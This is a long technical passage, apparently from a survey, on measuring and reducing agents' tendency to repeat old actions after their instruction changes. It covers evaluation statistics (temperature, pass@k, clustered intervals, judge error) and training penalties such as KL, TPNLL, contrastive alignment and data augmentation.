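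The test settings may cause some unreadable responses. In the placeholder experiment, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B could write at most 2,048 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the other models. Of Qwen3-8B's responses, 3.9% had no identifiable answer and 3.9% hit the token limit.

Sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software repair tasks. With one of two sets of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both 0.2 and 0. Temperature 0 did not make the results repeatable, because the way the hardware processes requests can still change the output.

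Lowering the temperature can also hide persistence. If a model gives the old action a 40% probability and one other action 60%, it repeats the old action in about 40% of samples at temperature 1 and in almost none at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In its example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being correct varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Temperature 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The suite should run every agent at the same temperature, the one the agents will use in practice. In the placeholder experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol ran at 1 and the other models at 0.7, which may account for some of the differences in their results.

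A score from a single attempt per task is unreliable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at a task and 0.10 on its third. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve set-ups ten times, and the best and worst runs of a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Xi and colleagues therefore report avg@8, the average over eight attempts at each task. Pass@k instead estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all of them do.

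If an agent succeeds in $s$ of $a$ attempts at a task, there are $\binom{a}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the attempts. Every attempt succeeds in $\binom{s}{k}$ of these choices, and every attempt fails in $\binom{a-s}{k}$. Pass^k is the fraction of choices in which every attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the fraction in which at least one does. For example, four successes in eight attempts give 28 possible pairs. Both attempts succeed in six pairs and both fail in another six, so pass^2 is 6/28, or 0.21, and pass@2 is 22/28, or 0.79. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with the other set of tools, the average success rate was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Pass@k is a poor guide to whether an agent follows instructions, because a user whose agent has bought the wrong kettle isn't helped if another attempt would have bought the right one.

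Step limits affect episode success but not single-action persistence. An agent that puts the phone in the drawer and then corrects itself needs extra steps, so a tight limit turns a recoverable mistake into a failure. Xi and colleagues allowed 20 turns in every test, although they trained with 30 in ALFWorld and 10 in WebShop. Liu and colleagues tested with 30 steps, so the two studies' ALFWorld scores are not directly comparable.

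In Xi and colleagues' study, WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit while the other three environments record only success or failure, so a held-out average mixes the two scales. Even averages on one scale can mislead. After RL, Qwen3-4B's persistence was 12.6% in ALFWorld, 2.6% in ScienceWorld and 34.8% in WebShop. The average is 16.6% if each environment gets equal weight and 18.2% if all responses are pooled, but neither figure describes any of the three environments well.

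An average can hide the effect of difficulty in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on mathematics problems of a different difficulty. The models' overall averages were nearly identical, but the gap between the model trained at a given level and the others widened as the problems became harder.

### Five responses to one pair are not five cases

Liu and colleagues' ALFWorld replacement test has 161 pairs, with five responses to each. Treating the 805 responses as independent would exaggerate the precision of the result. For example, if the history in one pair strongly suggests putting the phone in the drawer, all five responses are likely to put it there.

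Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if response $j$ to pair $i$ repeats the recorded action and 0 if it does not. Suppose that each $Y_{ij}$ has variance $\sigma^2$, that any two responses to the same pair have correlation $r$, and that different pairs are independent. The average of the $m$ responses to one pair then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}Y_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

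The first term in the middle expression comes from the $m$ individual variances, and the second from the $m(m-1)$ covariances between different responses. Averaging over $n$ pairs divides the variance by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

If all $nm$ responses were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/(nm)$. The factor $1+(m-1)r$ is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes it to Kish's work on survey sampling. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect.

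Liu and colleagues do not report $r$, but results from other agent tests give plausible values. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured a quantity that corresponds to $r$ here, the share of variance that comes from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. This share ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that often require tools. A pilot study for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated offices, found 0.48. The table applies these values to 161 pairs with five responses each, using Qwen3-8B's persistence of 14.3% in ALFWorld after SFT.

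| $r$ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% margin around 14.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 805 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.30 | 2.20 | 366 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.48 | 2.92 | 276 | ±4.1 points |
| 0.77 | 4.08 | 197 | ±4.9 points |
| 1 | 5.00 | 161 | ±5.4 points |

Testing new pairs narrows the margin more than collecting extra responses to existing ones. With $r = 0.48$, going from five responses per pair to ten would shrink the margin by about 5%, while using the same number of additional responses to test another 161 pairs would shrink it by 29%. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend using as many different tasks as possible before adding repetitions. However, one of their formulas for the standard error divides by the total number of attempts as if they were independent, so it gives margins that are too narrow.

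### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster bootstrap estimates the margin without requiring a value for $r$. For the ALFWorld test, each repetition draws 161 pairs at random from the original 161, with replacement, so some pairs repeat and others are left out. It keeps all five responses to each pair together and recalculates persistence. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

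Pairs that share a source should also be grouped together. One recorded task can supply several pairs, so Liu and colleagues resample source tasks instead of individual pairs. For the same reason, the number of independent cases may be below 161.

The correction can be large. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used fifteen tasks with five attempts each and found that intervals based on individual attempts were typically about 1.5 times too narrow, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.31. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, the correction widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but left the ranking of the models unchanged.

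To compare two agents, the computer should use the same random draw of pairs for both and calculate the difference each time. This removes much of the noise from having drawn easy or hard pairs. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}_A) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}_B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\bar{Y}_A, \bar{Y}_B)$$

If both agents' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library that calculates paired and clustered intervals from ordinary evaluation results.

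Intervals can still be wide after all this. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) measured a 10-point fall in GPT-5.4's average success on airline tasks, with a 95% interval from a 27.8-point fall to a 7.2-point rise. Dividing a small test set among the grid's fifteen cells will produce many results this uncertain.

Clustered methods also become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. This limits what any suite can show about new environments in general. Thousands of episodes in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop can give precise scores for those three environments, but they still provide only three clusters. Resampling test cases also leaves out the variation between training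 runs.

### Leakage and unreliable judges

An agent may pass a test from memory if the test goal was in its training data. Liu and colleagues excluded replacement goals whose text appeared in the SFT data, and also goals with the same structure, such as the same object, destination and treatment. Test goals could still share a template with training goals. An agent trained on "put a clean lettuce in diningtable" has seen most of "put a clean plate in shelf", so a stricter test leaves the whole task type out of training. If the training method uses altered instructions, the experimenter has to keep the test goals out of those instructions too.

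A leftover copy of the old goal in the test prompt causes the opposite problem, because the agent sees two conflicting goals and may reasonably follow the old one. ALFWorld prompts can state the goal more than once. To check every copy, Liu and colleagues confirm that the substitution can be reversed.

Keeping the training and test items separate may not be enough. Chen and colleagues compared models trained on a benchmark's training set with "oracle" models trained directly on its test set. With $P_{\text{oracle}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ as their accuracies on the test set, the Oracle Performance Gap is

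$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RL on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the accuracies were 74.00% and 74.04%, a gap of almost zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two sets are so alike that success on unseen problems reveals little about generalisation. But with SFT on the same benchmark, the accuracies were 64.2% and 42.0%, a relative gap of 35%. The gap therefore depends on the training method as well as the data, and RL may simply be poor at memorising test answers.

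Model judges also make errors. GPT-5.4 nearly always repeated its labels in the placeholder experiment, but a judge can repeat mistakes. Agreement can also be high by chance when one label dominates. If a judge gave one of two labels to a random 90% of responses on each of two passes, it would agree with itself 82% of the time.

Even an accurate judge can distort the rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose that 5% of an agent's actions pursue the old goal, and that the judge correctly classifies 95% of the actions that do and 95% of those that don't. The measured rate is

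$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$$

or 9.5%, almost twice the true rate. People should therefore check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including cases where it found nothing wrong. Where the environment can verify the outcome itself, as it can for a phone in a drawer, the test doesn't need a judge.

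## Training objectives that make the agent depend on its instruction

Developers whose agent keeps repeating old actions under new goals can change how they train it. One way is regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective to constrain what the model learns. With SFT, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the added term and $\lambda$ is its weight. The baseline agent has $\lambda = 0$.

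Some of these terms keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model, on the assumption that the base model's abilities are worth keeping. Others directly train the agent to make its response depend on the instruction. These aims differ even when the base model follows instructions well, because an agent can match its base model on all of its training data and still stop using its instruction.

### Staying close to the base model

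The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same responses, it is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the base model puts a book on the shelf or the desk with equal probability, and the fine-tuned agent chooses the shelf 90% of the time. With the agent as $p$ and the base model as $q$, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping them gives 0.51, so the order matters.

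In RL, the KL penalty subtracts this divergence from the reward. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the objective for an input $x$, which here contains both the instruction and the context, as

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

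$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the odds of success are $e^{1/\beta}$ times what they were. For a base model that succeeds 20% of the time and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the success rate rises to 65%. The successful responses keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do the failed ones. The penalty therefore preserves any preference of the base model that the reward does not override.

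The KL penalty cannot teach a model to use an instruction that it previously ignored. It treats each input separately, so it never compares the same context under two instructions. If the base model puts the book on the shelf whatever goal it is given, the penalty is smallest when the fine-tuned agent does the same.

The KL penalty can also fail to preserve a base model's ability to follow instructions. Suppose the base model puts the book on the shelf 90% of the time when told to, and 5% of the time when told to use the desk. After fine-tuning, the agent chooses the shelf 90% of the time in both cases. If every training instruction in this situation says "shelf", the KL penalty is zero, even though the agent no longer responds to the goal. A developer could discourage this change by applying the penalty to replacement instructions too, but the agent would then learn to treat those instructions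 as the base model does, including repeating its mistakes.

### Drift from the base model and forgetting

Staying close to the base model seems to protect other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then measured how much its scores fell on six unrelated benchmarks. RL without a KL penalty left those scores almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores substantially.

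To find out what predicted forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller network that they could train hundreds of times. It had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still classified clothing. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so networks with very different outputs could all be perfectly accurate.

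The best predictor of forgetting was $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averaged over inputs from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the same relationship explained 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with labels chosen to achieve perfect accuracy with the least possible drift, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. The amount of drift therefore seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

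A model tends to drift less under RL because it trains on its own attempts, which already had a fairly high probability under the model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a reward of 0 or 1 and under simplifying assumptions, RL converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model. They acknowledge that real neural networks do not generally meet these assumptions.

Chen and colleagues also found that RL forgets less than SFT. Training Llama-3.1-8B on an arithmetic game with SFT raised its score on the game by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4. Training it with GRPO raised its game score by 60.4 points, with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions, so most of the protection came from training on the model's own responses. Drift did not always predict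 forgetting in their experiments, so the relationship is less consistent than Shenfeld and colleagues suggest.

These studies measure whether a model keeps its general skills, but an agent could keep all of them and still put the phone in the drawer after being told to use the safe. Liu and colleagues included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 in their RL training, yet source-action persistence rose in all three environments. The weight was small, so a stronger penalty might still help.

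Lin and colleagues tried much stronger penalties with SFT in Sokoban. They used the KL penalty and an L2 penalty, which is the squared distance between the parameters of the fine-tuned and base models. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved with a penalty weight of 0.5. The last column gives the fake score, which is high when the model ignores the new names.

| Model and penalty | Original names | Numbered moves | Fake score |
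|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 92 | 0 | 83 |
| Llama, KL | 78 | 44 | 13 |
| Llama, L2 | 77 | 62 | 0 |
| Qwen, none | 99 | 0 | 98 |
| Qwen, KL | 95 | 0 | 88 |
| Qwen, L2 | 84 | 48 | 0 |

The L2 penalty helped both models, but the KL penalty helped only Llama. With the KL penalty, Llama's success still varied from 9% when the moves were letters to 77% when they were arbitrary symbols. In the card game, the KL penalty cut Llama's success under the original rules from 71% to 10%, and raised its success when the face cards counted as 5 to only 5%.

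The base models could read the new names but needed fine-tuning to solve the puzzles. A strong penalty preserves their ability to read the names but makes it harder for them to learn to solve the puzzles, which may be why it helped much less than varied prompts did.

### Scoring one response under two instructions

Liu and colleagues propose Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), which targets the link between instruction and response by measuring how much less likely a recorded response becomes when the goal changes. If the agent uses its goal, it should assign a lower probability to "place the book on the shelf" after an instruction to use the desk.

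For each training example, the method keeps the context $c_i$ and the recorded response $y_i$ but replaces the instruction $g_i$ with another, $g_i'$. The replacement is one of the ten training instructions closest in wording to $g_i$ by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. An unrelated instruction would often make the recorded response unlikely even for an agent that barely uses its instruction, so comparing it with $g_i$ would teach the agent little.

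The model then scores the response twice. $L_{\text{src}}$ is the mean NLL of its tokens under the original instruction, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the mean under the replacement. Their ratio is

$$\rho_{\text{cur}} = \frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\text{src}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon = 0.00001$ prevents division by zero. A ratio of about 1 means that the change of goal made no difference to the cost of this response.

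The right ratio depends on the example. Washing a lettuce is the right next step whether the clean lettuce has to go on the dining table or in the fridge, so the ratio there should be close to 1. At the moment of putting it down, the ratio should be higher. Liu and colleagues therefore compute the same ratio, $\rho_0$, with a frozen copy of the model from the start of fine-tuning, and use it as the reference for that example. The penalty for one example is

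$$\Omega_{\text{TPNLL}} = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\rho_0}{\rho_{\text{cur}}}\right)$$

The maximum makes this a hinge penalty, which is positive when the ratio is below the reference and zero otherwise. The training loss is the SFT loss plus the batch average of this penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.3.

Suppose that a response initially costs 1.0 under the original instruction and 1.5 under the replacement, so the reference ratio is 1.5. Later in training, the costs have fallen to 0.20 and 0.24. The model has learned to predict the response, but it now expects it almost as much under the wrong goal. The ratio is 1.2, and the penalty is

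$$\log 1.5 - \log 1.2 = 0.22$$

Multiplied by 0.3, the penalty adds 0.067 to this example's SFT loss of 0.20. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the loss on the recorded response under the replacement instruction or by lowering it further under the original, so part of the penalty's effect is to make the model fit the recorded response more closely. If the loss under the replacement were 0.30 instead of 0.24, the ratio would be back at 1.5 and the penalty would be zero.

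Like the KL penalty, TPNLL uses the frozen base model as a reference, so it trains the agent to retain the contrast that model already had, but not to strengthen it. If the base model's ratio is 1, an agent that ignores the change of goal incurs no penalty. Unlike the KL penalty, which discourages every change, TPNLL lets the agent's responses change freely in other ways.

### Three other ways to compare the costs

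Liu and colleagues compared TPNLL with three other terms, using the same pairs of instructions and the same weight of 0.3. NLL difference favours a higher cost under the replacement:

$$\Omega_{\text{diff}} = \log\left(1 + e^{L_{\text{src}} - L_{\text{rep}}}\right)$$

Margin hinge requires the gap between the two costs to be at least 0.5:

$$\Omega_{\text{margin}} = \max\left(0,\; 0.5 - (L_{\text{rep}} - L_{\text{src}})\right)$$

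Unlikelihood lowers the probability of each token of the recorded response under the replacement instruction:

$$\Omega_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid g', c, y_{<t})\right)$$

The table shows all four terms for the example, before they are multiplied by the weight. The unlikelihood values are calculated on the assumption that every token in the response has the same probability.

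| Cost under original / replacement | TPNLL | NLL difference | Margin hinge | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 1.50 (start) | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| 0.20 / 0.30 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1.35 |

With losses of 0.20 under the original instruction and 0.30 under the replacement, TPNLL is satisfied because the ratio is still 1.5. The margin hinge gives a penalty of 0.40 because the gap is only 0.10. The loss under the replacement would have to rise to 0.70, or 3.5 times the loss under the original, to satisfy the hinge.

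The margin hinge applies the same fixed margin to every example. When the agent is about to wash the lettuce, the hinge trains it to assign washing a lower probability under the replacement goal, even though that goal also requires washing. TPNLL avoids this if the base model already assigns the response about the same probability under both goals.

NLL difference has a similar but milder fault, because it never reaches zero and always rewards a wider gap. Unlikelihood also penalises tokens that any good response would contain, such as the tags around the action. A tag with a probability of 0.99 under the replacement contributes 4.6 to the sum, more than almost any other token, although the agent has to write it whatever the goal.

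But the ratio, unlike the fixed margin, can rise even when the effect of the goal hasn't changed. Some of the initial loss comes from things unrelated to the goal, such as an unfamiliar response format. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the format and lowers both losses by 0.8, from 1.0 and 1.5 to 0.2 and 0.7. The gap between them is still 0.5, but the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 3.5. The gap could now shrink to 0.1 before TPNLL imposed any penalty.

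The protection is even weaker when per-token losses are very low. Losses of 0.02 and 0.03 also have a ratio of 1.5, so TPNLL would give no penalty. Yet the model would reproduce an entire 100-token response 14% of the time under the original goal and 5% of the time under the wrong one. A study of the method should therefore report the difference between the two losses as well as their ratio.

### The version for reinforcement learning

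RL has no recorded responses to score, so Liu and colleagues use the agent's own failures. Each response with a negative advantage has a 30% chance of selection. The method copies each selected response, along with its context, to one of the ten most similar training instructions. The copy keeps its negative advantage $\hat{A}_i$. Without GRPO's clipping, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{perturb}} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid g_i', c_i)$$

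where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of selected responses. For a failure with an advantage of −0.6, the copy contributes $0.6\log\pi_\theta$. Training lowers this loss by making the response less likely under the replacement instruction.

This version shares a name with the SFT method but works differently. The ordinary GRPO update already makes the failed response less likely under the original instruction, and the copy makes it less likely under the replacement too. This does not train the agent to treat the two instructions differently, though it may still weaken habits that appear under many goals. This version also has no ratio, frozen reference or hinge. Because the two methods differ this much, evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does.

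A response that failed the original goal may also achieve the replacement goal. For example, an agent told to put the book on the shelf might put it on the desk instead. If the copy pairs that response with an instruction to put the book on the desk, it would train the agent not to follow the instruction. Such matches are more likely when the two instructions have similar wording. Checking each copied response against the new goal before using it would remove these cases.

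### Whether the term reaches the action

TPNLL averages the loss over the whole response, both reasoning and action, so the difference between the original and replacement instructions could come entirely from the reasoning. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which ten restate the task and five give the action, and every token has a loss of 0.2 under the original instruction. Under the replacement, the loss rises to 1.2 for each of the ten restating tokens and stays at 0.2 for the others. The average is then 0.30, so the ratio is 1.5 and the penalty in the example is zero, even though the action is just as likely as before.

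This concern is realistic because the agent in the cellphone example restated its new task correctly and then carried out the old one. A model can learn to copy the goal into its reasoning without learning to act on it.

The loss on the action tokens alone would not reliably show whether the action depends on the instruction. The model predicts each token of a recorded response from the tokens before it, so its prediction of the action is conditioned on reasoning written for the old goal. If that reasoning includes a statement that the book belongs on the shelf, even an agent that follows instructions well may give "shelf" a high probability in the action. The method may therefore do little to make the action depend on the instruction in just the cases where the reasoning states the goal most clearly.

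A better test would let the agent write new reasoning under each instruction and then measure the probability of the recorded action. Experimenters could also train two agents on the same data and budget, applying the penalty only to the restating tokens in one and only to the action tokens in the other. If the first agent completed just as many replacement goals as the second, restating the goal would be helping it to act on that goal. If the ratio stayed high while the agent kept repeating the old action, the objection would be correct. Liu and colleagues report lower persistence with TPNLL, so the term appears to change some actions, but that result does not show which tokens are responsible.

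### An earlier method that aligned internal states

The idea of training an agent to distinguish between instructions is older than TPNLL. In *LACMA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked on ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in which an agent sees camera images and receives a goal with step-by-step instructions. They noticed that existing agents did well in familiar rooms even without instructions.

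Their remedy was contrastive learning, which trains a model to bring matching items together and push others apart. Let $z_t$ be the agent's internal state at step $t$, which it uses to choose an action, and let $w_n$ be its internal representation of instruction $n$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\sum_t \log\frac{\exp(\langle z_t, w_{\text{pos}(t)}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_n \exp(\langle z_t, w_n\rangle/\tau)}$$

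Here $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ measures similarity, $w_{\text{pos}(t)}$ is the instruction for the current step, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates it from the alternatives, which include instructions for other steps of the same task and for steps of other tasks. With eight instructions, a state equally similar to all of them has a loss of $\log 8$, or 2.08. The loss approaches zero as the state becomes much more similar to the correct instruction than to the others.

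The contrastive loss alone raised success in unseen rooms only from 3.5% to 5.0%. Success reached 8.2% when Yang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict "meta-actions", short patterns of movement such as a step to the left. Training it to predict meta-actions without the contrastive loss lowered success to 2.7%.

Yang and colleagues then removed the step-by-step instructions but kept the overall goal. In familiar rooms, the baseline agent's success rate fell from 34.7% to 22.0%, and the LACMA agent's fell from 36.9% to zero. The researchers take this as evidence that LACMA is more sensitive to language. The agent clearly depended on those instructions, but its score of zero also suggests that it was brittle, because an agent that still knows its goal should sometimes reach it.

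LACMA has a gap much like the one in TPNLL, because its contrastive loss acts on the agent's internal state. In unseen rooms, a simple classifier could use that state to pick the current instruction out of 5,000 in 46.4% of cases, compared with 28.2% for the baseline, but the agent still completed fewer than one task in ten.

### Changing the data instead

None of these terms shows the agent what to do under the new goal. TPNLL can make "place the book on the shelf" less likely after an instruction to use the desk, but the agent has to learn the right action from other examples. Developers can add such examples to the training data. Varied prompts do this for action names and card values. State randomisation does not, because it adds irrelevant details to the observations without pairing any context with a second goal.

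CAST, by Glossop and colleagues, adds alternative commands to robot recordings, each with a matching movement. For navigation, it divides a recording into short segments such as "turn left" or "go forward". It then asks Gemini 2.5 Pro what else the robot could have done at the boundaries between segments. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, Gemini might propose going to a door on the left, with the short command "turn left". A separate, simpler policy turns the short command into a movement. This policy is less likely to ignore its commands because CAST derives them from the recorded movements.

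The method aims to raise the mutual information between the instruction $G$ and the action $A$ in a given context $C$. Let $B$ be the short command. Since $B$ depends only on the movement, it cannot carry more information about the instruction than the movement does, so

$$I(A;G\mid C) \;\geq\; I(B;G\mid C) = H(B\mid C) - H(B\mid G,C)$$

If every recording of a scene shows the same short command, the right-hand side is zero. If four commands are equally common and the instruction always determines which one applies, the right-hand side is $\log 4$, or 1.39. Neither mutual information nor the bound measures whether the labels are correct.

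This matters because many of the labels are wrong. Eleven people checked 440 of them and judged that about 70% of the alternative commands and about 60% of the commands describing what the robot had actually done were correct. Some of the alternative movements would probably have led to a collision.

Even with noisy labels, the robot trained with CAST succeeded about twice as often in 27 real-world navigation tasks as one trained on the original recordings with descriptive labels. For a robot arm, Glossop and colleagues report similar performance with and without CAST when the scene contained no distracting objects. When it did, CAST again doubled the success rate. This pattern supports the explanation that CAST made the arm use its commands, because more training data of any kind might have improved performance in both types of scene. The arm was tested on only six tasks, with ten trials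 each.

A text environment could supply more reliable alternatives than a vision-language model can. The replays that Liu and colleagues used to check their replacement goals could also produce training examples in which the same history leads to different actions under different instructions. Unlike TPNLL, this approach would require restoring the environment to earlier states and finding the correct actions, which may not be possible on a live website or a user's computer.

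## Comparing regularised agents with baseline agents

Researchers testing a regularisation term should compare the regularised agent with both the baseline agent and agents given simpler changes that might help as much. The regularised and baseline agents can also easily differ in more than the term. For example, researchers may spend weeks tuning their new method and leave the baseline at its default settings.

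### What to hold fixed

The two agents should share the same base model, data and number of updates, and use the same prompts, step limit and sampling temperature in the test. Liu and colleagues meet these conditions in their tests of TPNLL, the term that penalises an agent when changing the goal changes the loss on a recorded response too little.

TPNLL scores each recorded response under a second instruction, so it takes more computation than ordinary SFT for the same number of updates. Comparing TPNLL with other terms that use the same second instruction controls for this.

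Tuning effort is harder to equalise. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) examines variants of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. It notes that many earlier comparisons used fixed training settings instead of tuning them for each method, and argues that plain LoRA may be enough once its learning rate (the size of each update) is right. It also cites two published improvements to the LSTM, an older type of neural network, that turned out to come from more careful tuning.

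The choice of checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training, can reverse a comparison. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained models on mathematics for eight passes through the data instead of one, and their performance in other subjects first fell and then recovered. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also cites the opposite pattern, an early improvement followed by a decline. Liu and colleagues measured success at the final checkpoint of every run, so they could not pick a favourable one for their own method.

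After equal numbers of updates, one agent may generalise better only because it learned its training tasks faster. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with a regularised version called GEM and found that they generalised similarly once both had memorised the training problems equally well. A comparison should therefore report held-out success both at equal held-in success and after equal numbers of updates.

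### Stopping early

Early stopping is the alternative to a regularisation term that needs the least extra compute, because the earlier checkpoints usually exist already. Source-action persistence usually rises during SFT, so an agent from early in training would repeat fewer old actions, but it might also complete fewer tasks.

Early stopping helps when the agent learns its task before the harm appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that became less truthful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Early stopping avoided the loss in 11 of 13 cases, and the models kept 99% of their task performance on average. Where truthfulness fell as the model learned the task, no stopping point could preserve truthfulness without losing task performance.

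In Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, success under renamed moves rose briefly and then collapsed, so an early checkpoint would have beaten a late one there too. Liu and colleagues tracked persistence at seven checkpoints but measured success only at the last, so their results do not show whether a baseline agent would have matched TPNLL if its training had stopped earlier, for example after 200 updates.

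### Varied prompts against staying close to the base model

Varying the training prompts is another simple alternative, and the experiments by Lin and colleagues allow a comparison with the KL and L2 penalties. The table compares the best result for each penalty, over several weights, with ordinary SFT and SFT with varied prompts, all without written reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage success rate under the original rules, followed by the average under changed rules. The changed rules are three sets of move names in Sokoban and two values for the face cards in the card game.

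| Task and model | Ordinary SFT | Best KL penalty | Best L2 penalty | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Llama | 92 / 0 | 78 / 43 | 77 / 59 | 91 / 88 |
| Sokoban, Qwen | 99 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 84 / 36 | 91 / 88 |
| Cards, Llama | 71 / 0 | 10 / 5 | 56 / 21 | 82 / 68 |
| Cards, Qwen | 61 / 24 | 57 / 26 | 42 / 19 | 78 / 71 |

Varied prompts gave better results in all four cases under the changed rules, by at least 29 points. With Qwen in Sokoban, the strongest L2 penalty also cut success on two-box puzzles from 41% to 23%.

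The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents with varied prompts trained for fifteen passes through the data and the agents with penalties trained for five. Longer training probably did not produce the advantage of varied prompts, since ordinary SFT scored zero under the new move names after both five and fifteen passes. The scores with varied prompts also come from the checkpoints that did best on the tests. The Sokoban results for Qwen with the two weaker KL penalties are identical to Llama's in every column, probably because of a copying error, so the table uses only the strongest KL penalty for Qwen. None of these faults could plausibly explain gaps this large.

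A penalty that keeps the agent close to its base model is therefore a weak substitute for data in which the instruction matters. TPNLL is a different kind of term and needs its own comparison with such data. The first version of the study by Liu and colleagues, from June 2026, came closest to this comparison by including a method that used training instructions reworded by GPT-5.4. Averaged over the three environments, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 42.6% of held-out episodes after ordinary SFT, 43.4% with reworded instructions, 46.0% with TPNLL, and 42.5% with a method that trained the model to group similar instructions together and separate different ones.

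Rewording changes neither the goal nor the correct action, so it gives the agent no added incentive to use the goal. TPNLL has not yet been compared with training on data that pair one history with several goals and a correct action for each.

### The TPNLL results

The revised study of October 2026 compares five training objectives: ordinary SFT and four with a term that scores a response under two instructions (TPNLL, NLL difference, margin hinge and unlikelihood). Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B three times with each objective. Each run lasted 800 updates, and each test used 256 episodes per environment. The tests used two held-out task types in ALFWorld, the last task type of each topic in ScienceWorld, and a held-out 30% of product categories in WebShop.

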